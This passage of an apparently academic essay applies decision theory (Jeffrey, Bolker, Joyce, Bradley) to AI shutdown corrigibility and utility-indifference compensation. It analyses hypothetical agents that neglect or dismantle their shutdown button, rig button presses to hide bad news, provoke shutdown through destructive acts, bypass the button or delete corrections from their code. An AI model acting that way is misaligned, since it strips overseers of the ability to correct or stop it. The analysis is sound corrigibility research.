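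Soares and colleagues set f separately for each first action instead of using a single compensation for all acts. The compensation for starting the project is then 2, 4 or 4/3, depending on the representation, and the compensation for idling is always 0. Each act is worth what it would be worth if the agent kept running, which is 1 for the project and 0 for idling, so the agent starts the project at every c. This removes the disagreement about what the agent will do, but the representations still disagree about whether it would rather learn that it keeps running or that it shuts down. At c = 0.5 it prefers to learn that it keeps running (0.6 versus 0.33), at c = −0.5 the reverse is true, and it is indifferent only at c = 0.

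The disagreement about acts returns if the agent learns something between its act and the shutdown, because the designer must then set the compensation for each history. Suppose starting the project leads to an early test. If the test succeeds, finishing the project has desirability 1 and interrupting it has −1, as before. If the test fails, continuing would do damage, so it has desirability −1 and shutdown has 1. At c = 0, each of these four cases has probability 0.125.

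With compensation, the agent values each test result as much as it would value continuing to run after that result. After a failed test, the compensation is actually a deduction. At c = 0, success is worth 1 and failure −1, so starting the project is worth 0 on average and ties with idling. At c = 0.5, the values are 1 and −3, the average is −1, and the agent idles. At c = −0.5, they are 1 and −1/3, the average is 1/3, and the agent starts the project. In all three cases, the probability of a successful test is 0.5 given that the agent starts. So the more careful version of the method, which Armstrong proposed and Soares and colleagues recommend for longer problems, also depends on the representation.

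### When the designer has already chosen the representation

An engineer may find this worry strange, because someone who writes a planning program writes a utility function and a probability model into it and can calculate the compensation from those. The program doesn't use the other pairs that would fit the same preferences.

This reply is right for explicit planners. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. Its reward is 2 for every petrol car and 1 for every electric car until people decide they no longer want petrol cars and press a button. After that, the reward for a petrol car is −2. The agent can give up some production to lobby for an earlier or later press. If the reward for an electric car after the press is 1.5, the agent lobbies for a later press. If it is 2.5, the agent lobbies for an earlier one. The agent doesn't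 lobby only if the reward is exactly 2. People would have to find this value before starting the agent, so Holtman has the program calculate a balancing term when somebody presses the button. The program can do this because it contains the rewards and a copy of the simulated world, which it runs to predict the results of its actions.

The reply doesn't depend on what the planner really believes, because the designer changes quantities that the program uses, whether or not they count as beliefs and desires. The probabilities can be learned and mistaken, provided the program stores them separately from the utilities and the designer can read them. But on this reply, the designer still needs more than the agent's preferences. If we rewrote the project agent's program with the c = 0.5 probabilities and desirabilities, it would rank propositions the same way, but adding compensation to the old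 and new programs would produce agents that choose differently.

Nobody writes down a P and a U for a trained system. Developers choose a training signal, and the system may fail to learn a goal even if they specified it properly, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lists among the reasons for wanting to correct an AI. So we can't assume that a term in the reward becomes a term in the system's utility. To calculate compensation for the goal the system did learn, engineers would have to infer its probabilities and utilities, perhaps from its choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the known point that behaviour alone doesn't reveal both what an agent wants and how rationally it pursues it, so an observer has to add assumptions. By Bolker's theorem, c would be undetermined even if the agent were perfectly rational and we knew all its preferences.

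A wrong guess about the representation can leave the agent with a preference about shutdown, which compensation was supposed to remove. Suppose an engineer works from the c = 0 representation and pays the project agent 1 for shutdown, in units where finishing the project is worth 1. If the system makes its decisions with the c = 0.5 quantities, the payment is too small. It raises the value of shutdown from −1 to 0, and the system still prefers continued running, at 0.6. If the system uses the c = −0.5 quantities, the payment is too large. It raises the value of shutdown from −0.2 to 0.8, and the system now prefers shutdown to continued running, at 0.33. A trained system might also contain nothing that functions as separate probabilities and utilities, and then it is unclear what the engineer would add the payment to.

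Engineers could instead adjust a training reward until the system seemed indifferent to shutdown. In principle, they could check whether it was indifferent without knowing c. But all three compensated agents in the table pass that check, so the engineers would need to look at other preferences, such as the one between starting the project and idling, to tell which agent they had made. They would also need to decide which of these preferences they wanted. The original preferences don't determine that choice, unless the agent's judgements of what is more likely help to fix c.

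### Failures that don't depend on the representation

Compensation has problems even when everyone agrees on P and U. Soares and colleagues proved that when compensation is set separately for each act, the agent ranks its acts by how good they would be if nobody pressed the button. That ranking and the failures that follow from it are the same for every c.

First, the agent has no incentive to keep its shutdown button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and including code that stops the machines safely when someone presses the button would lower the value of its ordinary work from 10 to 9.9. After a press, the agent's shutdown utility is 0 with the code and −1,000 without it, so its compensation is 9.9 with the code and 1,010 without it. The agent therefore expects a total of 9.9 if it includes the code and 10 if it leaves it out. The compensation cancels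 any loss under U_S, however large. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, traces this to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which makes the compensation larger when the agent expects to do worse at shutdown.

Armstrong had already conceded that an indifferent AI might dismantle its off-button for raw materials, and that designers would have to combine indifference with more active measures. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers one such measure, a separate reward for keeping the button working. The agent ranks its utilities lexicographically, using a lower-ranked one only to break ties in those above it, and the utility for the task comes last.

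A second failure is that the agent may arrange for presses to coincide with bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit itself to destructive behaviour after every disappointment, so that people would press it. Soares and colleagues compare this to the "managing the news" that critics associate with evidential decision theory, and suggest that some kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix it.

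The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) considers an agent that receives, for shutting down, the utility it would have expected from the moment when someone could press the button. The agent accepts shutdown if avoiding that moment would lose it even a little utility. But it bypasses the button if it can gain slightly by doing so, perhaps by reusing the hardware. Compensation that adjusts to keep the agent exactly indifferent removes this incentive, but then the agent's preferences often don't determine what it will do.

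The agent also has no reason to keep the correction in its own code. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest slightly reducing the part that subtracts the new reward, so that deleting the correction would slightly lower the agent's expected reward.

Several later designs fix some of these faults. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe causal indifference, which evaluates the agent's utility under an intervention that sets the shutdown instruction. The agent then prepares to follow whichever instruction comes and avoids building successors that ignore it, but it still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed. Holtman proves that his design meets all five conditions set by Soares and colleagues, including the one about successors. A later version of his paper mentions a case of an agent that meets all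 five but is still less corrigible than one would like. *The Veto Variable* still treats stable indifference as an unsolved problem.

Hudson avoids the need for an exact balance. His agent can refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. It cares only about its immediate reward, which is the value it predicts for its action if it refuses updates, whether or not it actually refuses, plus a bonus if it accepts them. With any positive bonus, the agent accepts updates and takes the action that would be best if it refused them. That choice depends only on how the actions rank given refusal, so it should also be the same at every c. But the agent still has no reason to avoid an action that blocks updates if blocking them loses no value, so Hudson recommends ensuring that disrupting the update channel loses at least a little.

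## Joyce's remedy: adding the agent's judgements of what is more likely

An observer who knows all of an agent's preferences may still not know how likely the agent thinks shutdown is, which of its acts it expects to bring about shutdown, or how much compensation would make it indifferent to shutdown, because all of these depend on c. Joyce's remedy is to supplement the agent's preference ranking with a confidence ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are, without assigning them numbers. For example, the agent might rank shutdown as at least as likely as rain.

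### Preference, belief and coherence

Joyce splits Jeffrey's theory into a requirement on preferences, a requirement on beliefs and a link between them.

- Preference: at least one pair of P and V that obeys the averaging equation fits the agent's preference ranking.
- Belief: at least one probability function fits the agent's confidence ranking.
- Coherence: if X is more probable than Y in every representation of the agent's preferences, the agent finds X more likely than Y.

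Jeffrey's book contained axioms for preference only. Joyce attributes this to a tradition, running from Ramsey through the statistician Bruno de Finetti to Savage, that tried to derive the laws of probability from the laws of rational preference. The project agent shows that this doesn't work in Jeffrey's theory, because an agent can meet the requirements on preference and coherence without having beliefs that obey the laws of probability.

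### What preferences reveal about likelihood

Some comparisons of likelihood follow from preferences because they hold in every representation. These comparisons make up the manifest confidence ranking. The probability P_c(X) = P(X) + cP(X)V(X) is linear in c, so to compare two propositions in every representation, we only need to check the two ends of the range of c, which are −1 and 1 for the project agent.

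| Proposition | Probability as c nears −1 | Probability as c nears 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down (S) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Keeps running (not-S) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Starts the project | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Idles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Starts the project and shuts down | 0.5 | 0 |
| Starts the project and keeps running | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent's preferences show that it finds starting the project and idling equally likely, and idling more likely than an interrupted project. They don't show whether it finds S more likely than not-S, because the order reverses between the two columns. S and not-S each contain one idle row with probability 0.25, so S is more likely than not-S exactly when an interrupted project is more likely than a finished one. Those are the agent's worst and best outcomes, and Joyce notes that propositions at opposite ends of the ranking are the ones whose likelihoods can't be compared using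 preferences.

This permits incoherent beliefs. Suppose the agent finds shutdown more likely than starting the project, and continued running more likely than idling. No probability function allows this, because starting and idling each have probability 0.5, so shutdown and continued running would each have to exceed 0.5. But the agent's preferences determine neither comparison, so it has broken no rule about preference or coherence. Joyce shows that the same can happen whenever an agent's desirabilities have limits, and he concludes that the laws of probability must be a separate requirement on belief.

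### The theorem

The separate requirement consists of de Finetti's axioms for comparing likelihoods and a continuity condition from the mathematician Villegas. De Finetti's axioms are as follows.

- For any X and Y, the agent finds X at least as likely as Y, or Y at least as likely as X.
- If it finds X at least as likely as Y, and Y at least as likely as Z, it finds X at least as likely as Z.
- It finds the certain truth more likely than a contradiction.
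- If Z is incompatible with X and with Y, the agent finds X at least as likely as Y exactly when it finds "X or Z" at least as likely as "Y or Z".

Villegas's condition concerns an infinite list of propositions. If, for every n, the disjunction of the first n is no more likely than Y, then the disjunction of the whole list is also no more likely than Y.

Villegas proved in 1964 that exactly one probability function fits a confidence ranking that meets these conditions, provided that the agent can always divide a proposition with some likelihood into less likely parts. These divisions allow numerical probabilities to be derived from comparisons. For example, if an agent can split the certain truth into 1,000 equally likely pieces, and finds X more likely than 374 of them together but less likely than 376, X must have a probability between 0.374 and 0.376. Splitting it into more equally likely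 pieces gives a narrower range.

Without endless division, comparisons may or may not be enough to determine the probabilities. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a draft by the philosopher Edward Elliott, describes an agent that finds three of four possibilities equally likely and the fourth as likely as any two of those together. The probabilities can then only be 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. But if an agent considers just two possibilities and finds one more likely, the probability of that one could be anything between 0.5 and 1.

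Two further axioms link the agent's confidence to its preferences. The first says when an agent must treat X as having no chance of being true. It must do so exactly when there is some Y, incompatible with X and at a different level of the preference ranking, such that "X or Y" is level with Y. If X had any chance of being true, it would pull "X or Y" away from Y. (Joyce's printed version omits the word "incompatible", but the axiom needs it. Let X be the interrupted project and Y be shutdown. "X or Y" is then just shutdown, which is level with itself, so without the restriction the agent would have to regard an interrupted project as impossible.)

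The second axiom adapts Bolker's impartiality test. If Z is incompatible with both X and Y, the agent must find X at least as likely as Y whenever its preferences show either of these patterns:

- Z ≻ (Y or Z) ≻ (X or Z) ≻ X ≿ Y
- Y ≿ X ≻ (X or Z) ≻ (Y or Z) ≻ Z

In the first pattern, Z is better than both X and Y. Joining X to Z gives a worse result than joining Y to Z, although X is at least as good as Y. This can only be because X is more likely than Y. In the second pattern, Z is worse than both, and joining X to Z gives a better result than joining Y to Z, although X is no better than Y. Again, X must be more likely.

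For example, suppose someone will toss three fair coins, and the results are independent of everything the agent cares about. Let Z be the finished project, X be "idles and keeps running", and Y be "starts the project, shuts down, and the first two coins land heads". At c = 0, Y has probability 0.0625. "Y or Z" has desirability (0.25 − 0.0625)/0.3125 = 0.6, and "X or Z" has 0.5. This is the first pattern, so the agent must find X at least as likely as Y. The axiom doesn't apply to a comparison of the interrupted project with the finished one, because nothing ranks above both or below both.

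Joyce's theorem concerns an agent whose preferences obey Bolker's axioms, whose confidence ranking obeys de Finetti's axioms and Villegas's continuity condition, and whose two rankings together obey the linking axioms. Exactly one probability function fits both rankings, and the desirability function is fixed except for its zero and unit. Joyce doesn't list endless division among the conditions on belief, presumably because Bolker's algebra already provides it. He gives the full proof in the chapter *Evidential Decision Theory* of his 1999 book.

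The confidence ranking alone determines a probability function p, and Bolker's theorem gives the family of pairs P_c and V_c. The proof shows that p is one of the P_c. Suppose two propositions are ranked equally in preference, and P gives one a higher probability. Take a third proposition that is incompatible with both and ranked differently. Its disjunction with the more probable proposition is further from it in value than its disjunction with the other, so by the second linking axiom the agent finds the more probable proposition at least as likely as the other. Within each preference level, therefore, p and P put propositions in the same order, and because propositions can be divided endlessly, p must be a fixed multiple of P at that level. The averaging argument behind Bolker's uniqueness theorem then shows that this multiple is 1 + cV for some c.

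To find c, we need the agent's confidence in only one proposition X. Joyce's formula, for any X with positive desirability, is

c = [p(X) − P(X)] / [P(X)V(X)].

### Measuring c with neutral propositions

The formula needs a value for p(X), but the agent supplies only comparisons of which propositions are more likely. Neutral propositions have the same probabilities in every representation, so an observer who knows the agent's preferences already knows these probabilities. The observer can then measure p(X) by finding which neutral propositions the agent judges more likely than X and which it judges less likely.

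The coins provide such marks. Each of the eight possible sequences of heads and tails is neutral and has probability 1/8, so "exactly two coins land heads" has probability 3/8 whatever c is. Suppose the project agent finds shutdown exactly as likely as this. Then p(S) = 0.375 and p(not-S) = 0.625. Since Joyce states the formula for positive desirabilities, we apply it to not-S, which has probability 0.5 and desirability 0.5 at c = 0:

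c = (0.625 − 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

(Using S itself gives the same answer, because both the numerator and the denominator change sign.)

One judgement thus picks out the representation in which an interrupted project is unlikely but very bad. It also commits the agent to other judgements. For example, the agent must judge finishing the project and shutdown equally likely, because both have probability 0.375 at c = 0.5. If it doesn't, its two rankings violate the axioms and no single pair of P and V fits both.

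Some judgements about S would violate them on their own. If the agent assigned shutdown a probability of 0.9, the formula would give c = −1.6, and the finished project would have a probability of −0.15. The agent can't coherently hold this opinion, since its preferences keep the probability of shutdown below 0.75.

The theorem assumes a complete confidence ranking over endlessly divisible propositions, which no real system is likely to have, but finding c requires much less information. If the agent finds shutdown less likely than continued running, c must be positive. If it also finds a finished project less likely than shutdown, c must be less than 0.5. More comparisons would narrow the range. For this agent, c equals 2 − 4p(S), so an error of one percentage point in the probability of shutdown changes c by 0.04.

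A philosopher who thinks agents shouldn't assign probabilities to their own acts may object that the confidence ranking includes propositions such as "the agent starts the project". The agent can compare shutdown with coin tosses without considering its own acts, but the resulting P still assigns probabilities to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have argued in reply to Levi that such probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

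### What the indefinite statements now say

Several statements about the project agent had no definite truth value when we knew only its preferences. The table shows whether each one becomes true or false if we also know that the agent finds shutdown less likely than continued running, and if we know that it finds shutdown exactly as likely as two heads in three tosses.

| Question about the project agent | Shutdown less likely than running (c between 0 and 1) | Shutdown as likely as two heads (c = 0.5) |
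|---|---|---|
| How likely does it think shutdown is? | Between 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.375 |
| How bad is shutdown, compared with how good running is? | Between 1 and 3 times as bad | 5/3 times as bad |
| How large is the gap between them, as a share of the range from worst to best? | Anything between 0 and 50% | 40% |
| Does it expect starting the project, rather than idling, to go with a higher chance of shutdown? | No, a lower one | No, 0.25 against 0.5 |
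| If a fixed timetable decides about shutdown, which act does the causal rule favour? | Idling | Idling, by half the value of a finished project |
| If designers add the same compensation to every shutdown outcome, which act will it prefer? | Idling | Idling, 0.8 against 0.4 |

The middle column is encouraging, because a single rough comparison settles the direction of almost everything. We can predict that uniform compensation would make the agent idle without knowing how likely it thinks shutdown is. But we can't tell from the comparison whether the agent is nearly indifferent to shutdown, because the gap could be almost any share of the range up to half. To establish near indifference in this sense, we need a fairly precise value of c.

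Even with a precise value, V has an arbitrary zero and unit, as temperature does, so ratios of differences are definite but the size of a single difference isn't. The causal verdict also depends on the agent's belief that its acts don't affect the timetable. An ordinary confidence ranking doesn't include that belief, but Joyce's theorem about suppositions is designed to.

### Agents that are indifferent to shutdown

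The button agent's probability of shutdown can't be used to find c, because it is 0.5 whatever c is. In Joyce's formula, V(S) and p(S) − P(S) are both 0, so the result is zero divided by zero. More generally, the formula multiplies any error in p(X) by 1/(P(X)|V(X)|), so when the agent is nearly indifferent to shutdown, a small error in its probability of shutdown can make the estimate of c useless.

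We need a proposition that the agent cares about, such as the proposition that it gets one of its two good outcomes: either it leaves the button alone and shuts down, or it tries to block the button and keeps running. At c = 0, this proposition has probability 0.7, and its probability times its desirability is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Its probability in representation c is therefore 0.7 + c.

Shutdown has probability 0.5 whatever the value of c, so comparing another outcome's likelihood with it can determine c. If the agent judges a good outcome exactly as likely as shutdown, 0.7 + c is 0.5 and c is −0.2. The chance of shutdown is then 0.5 whether the agent leaves the button alone or tries to block it, so the agent doesn't expect its act to affect that chance. If it judges a good outcome as likely as getting at least one head in two tosses, c is 0.05. It then expects shutdown with probability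 0.80 if it leaves the button alone and 0.29 if it tries to block it. Designers would surely want to know which of these agents they had, but they couldn't find out by asking only about the overall likelihood of shutdown.

### Whether beliefs are more than preferences

Joyce's remedy assumes that an agent can have opinions about likelihood that don't show in its preferences. Someone who thinks beliefs are nothing more than preferences will reject this assumption. Under the corresponding principle, which Joyce calls Manifestation, a rational agent can find X at least as likely as Y only if X is at least as probable as Y in every representation of its preferences. If that were true, the project agent could not have an opinion about whether shutdown is more likely than continued running, so asking for one would be pointless.

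Joyce regards Manifestation as a leftover from behaviourism, and he thinks Jeffrey's theory gives a reason to reject it even without a general argument against behaviourism. Since the range of c depends on the agent's best and worst outcomes, Manifestation would allow an agent with stronger desires to hold more beliefs.

The project agent's preferences don't settle whether shutdown is more likely than two heads in three tosses. But if "idles and shuts down" again contains two tiny, equally probable parts with desirabilities of 100 and −100, c must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and the probability of shutdown must be within 0.0025 of one half. According to Manifestation, the agent couldn't have had an opinion on the matter before, but must now find shutdown more likely than the two heads. Yet it has learned nothing about coins or shutdown, and only how much it cares about two remote possibilities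 has changed.

Joyce's other example is a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire. She can still think some events unlikely and treat one thing as evidence for another. But her preferences leave far more than c undetermined. If every proposition has desirability 0, the averaging equation holds for any probability function, so we can infer nothing about her beliefs from her preferences.

A pragmatist's main alternative is to keep the idea that preferences fix beliefs but replace Jeffrey's theory with one that gives a unique probability. Joyce answers that such theories get uniqueness only by assuming implausibly rich sets of preferences.

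Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, discusses a similar case from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek. Their monk believes that Everest stands across the valley and K2 doesn't, but is indifferent among all things and so has no reason to bet on either. Elliott thinks the point of the case stands even if nobody could be so indifferent, since even a monk would rather avoid a kick in the shins. On almost any decision theory, some agents with ordinary preferences, including the project agent, could have any of several sets of beliefs.

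Elliott accepts that an agent's preferences at a given time don't always determine its beliefs, but he still gives preferences a special place in explaining what degrees of belief are. If someone values a dollar, the value to them of a bet that pays a dollar if X is true lies some fraction of the way from nothing to a dollar, and that fraction is roughly their degree of belief in X. Elliott argues that this role in decisions is the main justification for putting numbers on beliefs. He reads Ramsey in the same way. For Ramsey, a belief is a cause of preferences, and its strength shows in how it affects an agent's decisions under suitable conditions.

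This is a more defensible pragmatism than Manifestation, and it leaves Joyce's remedy intact. If beliefs cause preferences, different combinations of beliefs and desires can cause the same preferences, so it is reasonable to look for further evidence about which combination an agent has. Elliott mentions one kind of evidence that doesn't depend on asking the agent. David Lewis held that a good interpretation should make an agent's choices rational and credit the agent with beliefs that make sense given the evidence it has had. If the project agent has records of past projects, and one in four ended in a shutdown, an interpreter following Lewis would presumably favour c = 0.5, where the probability of shutdown given the project is 0.25.

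In the *Qualitative Grounds* draft, Elliott proves a theorem that, like Joyce's, takes preference and confidence as separate starting points, an idea the draft traces to a 1974 paper by Jeffrey. The draft notes that Joyce puts so many conditions on the confidence ranking that it fixes the probabilities by itself. Elliott puts few conditions on the ranking and uses preferences to settle any probabilities it leaves open. For instance, if an agent finds one of two possibilities more likely, its preferences between bets can show how much more likely. Preferences can fill the gaps in a sparse confidence ranking, just as confidence settles what preferences leave open in Jeffrey's theory. Engineers who could get only a few judgements of likelihood from a system would depend on both.

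The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that explains choices, though some have recently argued that preferences are just patterns of choice, at least for empirical economics. Anyone who already accepts such preferences as facts about the agent has little reason to reject the agent's judgements of what is more likely.

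### Whether the resulting numbers describe the agent

Even a unique representation might not describe what goes on inside the agent. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller even though it isn't one. They also ask us to imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. He now thinks that a certain course of action would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. A theorem that works from his preferences would still assign him his old beliefs and desires.

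Meacham and Weisberg argue that the reply that minds don't work like that is a psychological claim and needs evidence, and that the evidence about people is unfavourable. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid one. If we define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem gives, we avoid this evidence, but we have no reason to think the number has much to do with belief.

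Joyce's theorem handles the Holmes example better than most because it takes the agent's actual confidence as an input. After the blow, Holmes's confidence ranking would probably clash with his preferences, and no pair of P and V would fit both. But the clash isn't guaranteed. Suppose a blow to the project agent changes its beliefs from those at c = 0 to those at c = 0.5, but not its preferences or desires. The new beliefs fit the old preferences, and the theorem assigns an interrupted project a desirability of −3, though its actual desirability for the agent is still −1. Joyce's remedy uses the agent's own beliefs instead of inferring them, but it still infers desires, on the assumption that the agent's preferences come from its beliefs and desires by averaging.

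A related doubt is whether the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that the preferences of someone who maximizes expected utility also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we change the rule for combining them with utilities. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, another of Elliott's drafts, sets out the example. We replace every probability p with 9p + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. To evaluate an act, we multiply the utility of each possible result by its new degree of belief, subtract that utility, and add up these amounts. The total is always nine times the old expected utility, so the ranking of acts stays the same.

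A confidence ranking can't exclude Zynda's numbers, because 9p + 1 puts propositions in the same order as p. If shutdown has probability 0.375 and continued running has 0.625, the new figures are 4.375 and 6.625, so shutdown is still less likely. Whether this matters depends on what the numbers represent. Elliott's draft defends a view it calls structural realism, on which Zynda's numbers and the usual probabilities are two notations for the same state of mind, as long as the rule for combining them with utilities changes too. The draft doesn't extend this equivalence to representations that pair a quite different probability function with compensating changes in utility and can reverse which of two events is more likely.

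By that standard, changing c changes the agent's beliefs, since it can change whether shutdown is more or less likely than continued running. Joyce's remedy would then remove the freedom that matters and leave only a choice of notation. A stricter realist, who thinks at most one set of numbers can be right, would need another reason to prefer probabilities to Zynda's figures. That choice would hardly affect the verdicts about shutdown, since we could translate them from one notation to the other.

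### Whether the freedom is harmless imprecision

One could also leave c open and treat the range of representations as a description of an agent with imprecise opinions. The project agent's probability of shutdown would then be "somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75", and it would have no more precise value. Joyce notes that Jeffrey didn't insist that a rational person's beliefs fit only one probability function. Elliott considers a similar response to the monk case, that there is no fact about which of several sets of beliefs the monk has.

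The imprecision is harmless for an evidential decision theorist. But anyone who applies the causal rule, adds compensation to the agent's utility, or asks whether the agent expects an act to prevent its shutdown needs a value of c, and calling the agent imprecise doesn't tell them which one to use.

The imprecision would also be strange. We would expect an agent's opinions to be vague when it has little evidence and to sharpen as it learns more, but the range of c depends on the agent's best and worst outcomes. Because the button agent happens to be indifferent, its probability of shutdown is exactly 0.5 even if it knows almost nothing about its operators. The project agent's probability of shutdown remains vague even if it has watched its operators for years.

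A confidence ranking lets us distinguish an agent that has no definite opinion from one whose opinion can't be determined from its preferences alone. Two agents could share all of the project agent's preferences, even though one considers shutdown exactly as likely as two heads in three tosses and the other has no view on how the two compare. For the first agent, c is 0.5. The second doesn't meet de Finetti's requirement that an agent compare every pair of propositions. Joyce reads that requirement as Jeffrey would, as a demand that the agent be able to fill the gaps coherently, so the second agent's lack of opinion needn't be irrational. But several values of c then describe that agent equally well, and designers who wanted to compensate it for shutdown would have to choose one themselves.

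## Other conditions that make probability unique, and what they demand of the agent

Joyce fixes c by adding the agent's judgements of what is more likely. Several other theories also derive a unique probability, most of them from preferences alone. To do so, they assume more about what the agent cares about, what it can rank, or which chances it accepts, and some of these assumptions fit badly with an agent that may shut down.

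### Desirabilities without limits

The range of c shrinks as the agent's best and worst outcomes move apart. Two tiny, equally probable parts of "idles and shuts down", with desirabilities of 100 and −100, kept the project agent's c between −0.01 and 0.01. Suppose the row also contains a pair of parts at 1,000 and −1,000, another at 10,000 and −10,000, and so on without end, each pair a hundred times less probable than the one before. Each pair cancels, so the numbers in the agent's original table stay the same. But c must now be 0, because any other value gives some part a negative probability. At c = 0.0005, for example, the formula multiplies the probability of the part at −10,000 by 1 − 5 = −4.

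Desirability has to be unbounded both above and below for this to work. Suppose there is no limit to how bad things can get, but nothing is better than finishing the project, which has desirability 1. Mild benefits can offset the disasters, so that the row still averages 0. The disasters rule out every positive c, but every c between −1 and 0 is still allowed, and the probability of shutdown can be anything from 0.5 up to 0.75. Whether desirability has a lower limit also depends on the representation. At c = −0.5 the new desirability is 0.5V/(1 − 0.5V), which approaches −1 as V falls, so in that representation nothing is worse than −1. For Joyce, a preference ranking is unbounded only if every utility function that represents it is unbounded, so this ranking doesn't qualify. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would fail in the opposite direction, since no outcome is worse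 for it than having no paperclips.

Joyce's objection to unbounded preferences is the St Petersburg paradox, with prizes measured in utility. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, the agent gets an outcome with desirability 2ⁿ. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The agent should therefore give up any ordinary good to play, although it is practically certain to win only a finite prize. An agent whose desirabilities have an upper limit avoids this problem, because no outcome is good enough to be one of the later prizes.

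A defender could reply that the agent's probabilities may fall fast enough to keep every expected value finite, as they do in the example with the pairs. Bolker's theory requires this, since every proposition in the ranking must have a finite desirability. But then the agent must give zero probability to the proposition that someone is offering it the St Petersburg gamble, which seems unreasonable if someone has just made the offer.

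An agent with a limited task has a best and a worst outcome, so its desirabilities are bounded and it can't meet this condition. That is probably for the better, because an agent whose desirabilities had no upper limit might risk a great deal for a tiny chance of an enormously desirable outcome. Few designers would accept that behavior to make the probability of shutdown unique.

### Preferences about conditionals

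*The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (Bradley 1997) treats Jeffrey's non-uniqueness as a precise statement of the general problem that observed behaviour doesn't settle which beliefs and desires we should attribute to someone. Bradley's solution is to add conditionals, such as "if the agent starts the project, it keeps running", to the things the agent ranks.

Bradley accepts the philosopher Ernest Adams's thesis that the probability of "if X then Y" is the probability of Y given X. This conditional differs from what logicians call the material conditional, such as "either the agent doesn't start the project or it keeps running", which Jeffrey's algebra already contains. David Lewis and others proved that conditionals can't in general have the probabilities Adams gives them if they obey the same logic as ordinary propositions. Many philosophers concluded that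 Adams was wrong, but Bradley thinks the way people reason with conditionals supports Adams, and he gives conditionals a different logic.

With the desirability of the certain truth at 0, his equation for the desirability of a conditional is

V(if X then Y) = P(X)[V(X and Y) − V(X)].

The conditional matters only if X is true, so the equation weights the gain from Y by the probability of X. For the project agent, "if it starts the project, it keeps running" has desirability 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 at c = 0. The second and fourth rows of the table below show how changing c affects conditionals.

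| What the agent learns | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps running | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| If it starts the project, it keeps running | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either a coin lands heads and it finishes the project, or the coin lands tails and a shutdown interrupts the project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| If the coin lands heads, it finishes the project, and if the coin lands tails, a shutdown interrupts the project | 0 | −1 | 0.33 |

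The three representations rank all ordinary propositions in the same order, but they disagree about where conditionals fall in that ranking. At c = 0.5 the agent would rather learn that it keeps running than learn the conditional in the second row. At c = −0.5 it has the opposite preference, and at c = 0 it is indifferent. These preferences differ because continued running is evidence about whether the agent starts the project. Given that it keeps running, the probability that it started is 0.5, 0.6 or 1/3, depending on c. The conditional carries no such evidence, because its desirability uses the unconditional probability of starting, which is always 0.5.

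The coin rows show more directly how conditionals separate belief from desire. In the third row, the probabilities of finishing and of interruption shift with c and exactly offset the changes in desirability. In the fourth row, the coin fixes both weights at one half, so only the desirabilities can vary. If the agent ranks the fourth row below idling, then an interrupted project is further below neutral than a finished one is above it, and c is positive.

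Bradley's theorem generalizes Ramsey's method. Bradley starts from propositions that are similar to Ramsey's ethically neutral ones and that the agent considers as likely as not, and uses them to add desirabilities. If the agent is indifferent between "X if heads, Y if tails" and "Z if heads, no change if tails", the desirability of Z is the sum of those of X and Y. This gives a scale for desirability, which he then uses to measure probabilities. Under his conditions, the probability function is unique and the desirability function is fixed except for its zero and unit. Bradley had proved the same uniqueness for an earlier version of the theorem in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* (1998).

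Joyce objects that the 1998 theorem assumes too rich a set of propositions. Whichever two propositions X and Y we pick, it must be possible to add some Z to Y so that "Y and Z" ranks level with X. If X is the finished project and Y the interrupted one, some further circumstance Z must make an interrupted project exactly as good as a finished one. The project agent doesn't meet this condition, because it assigns desirability −1 to every way of being interrupted.

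The later paper has a similar condition. Bradley admits that it is strong, but says its function is technical, making the theorem easier to prove without determining its content. Another of his axioms requires that for any two prospects there be a third whose desirability is the sum of theirs. Applied repeatedly, this axiom would make desirability unbounded. He notes that he could restrict it to prospects within certain bounds, but that this would make the mathematics much harder.

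The reply is fair as a point about measurement. The comparisons in the table needed no such circumstance Z, and one preference of the right kind fixes c if the agent values conditionals by Bradley's equation. But the theorem was supposed to show that a rational agent must value conditionals this way, and it doesn't show this for an agent that doesn't meet its conditions. Bradley (2015) concedes in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that such theorems can justify a decision theory only to people who already share some assumptions about rational belief and desire.

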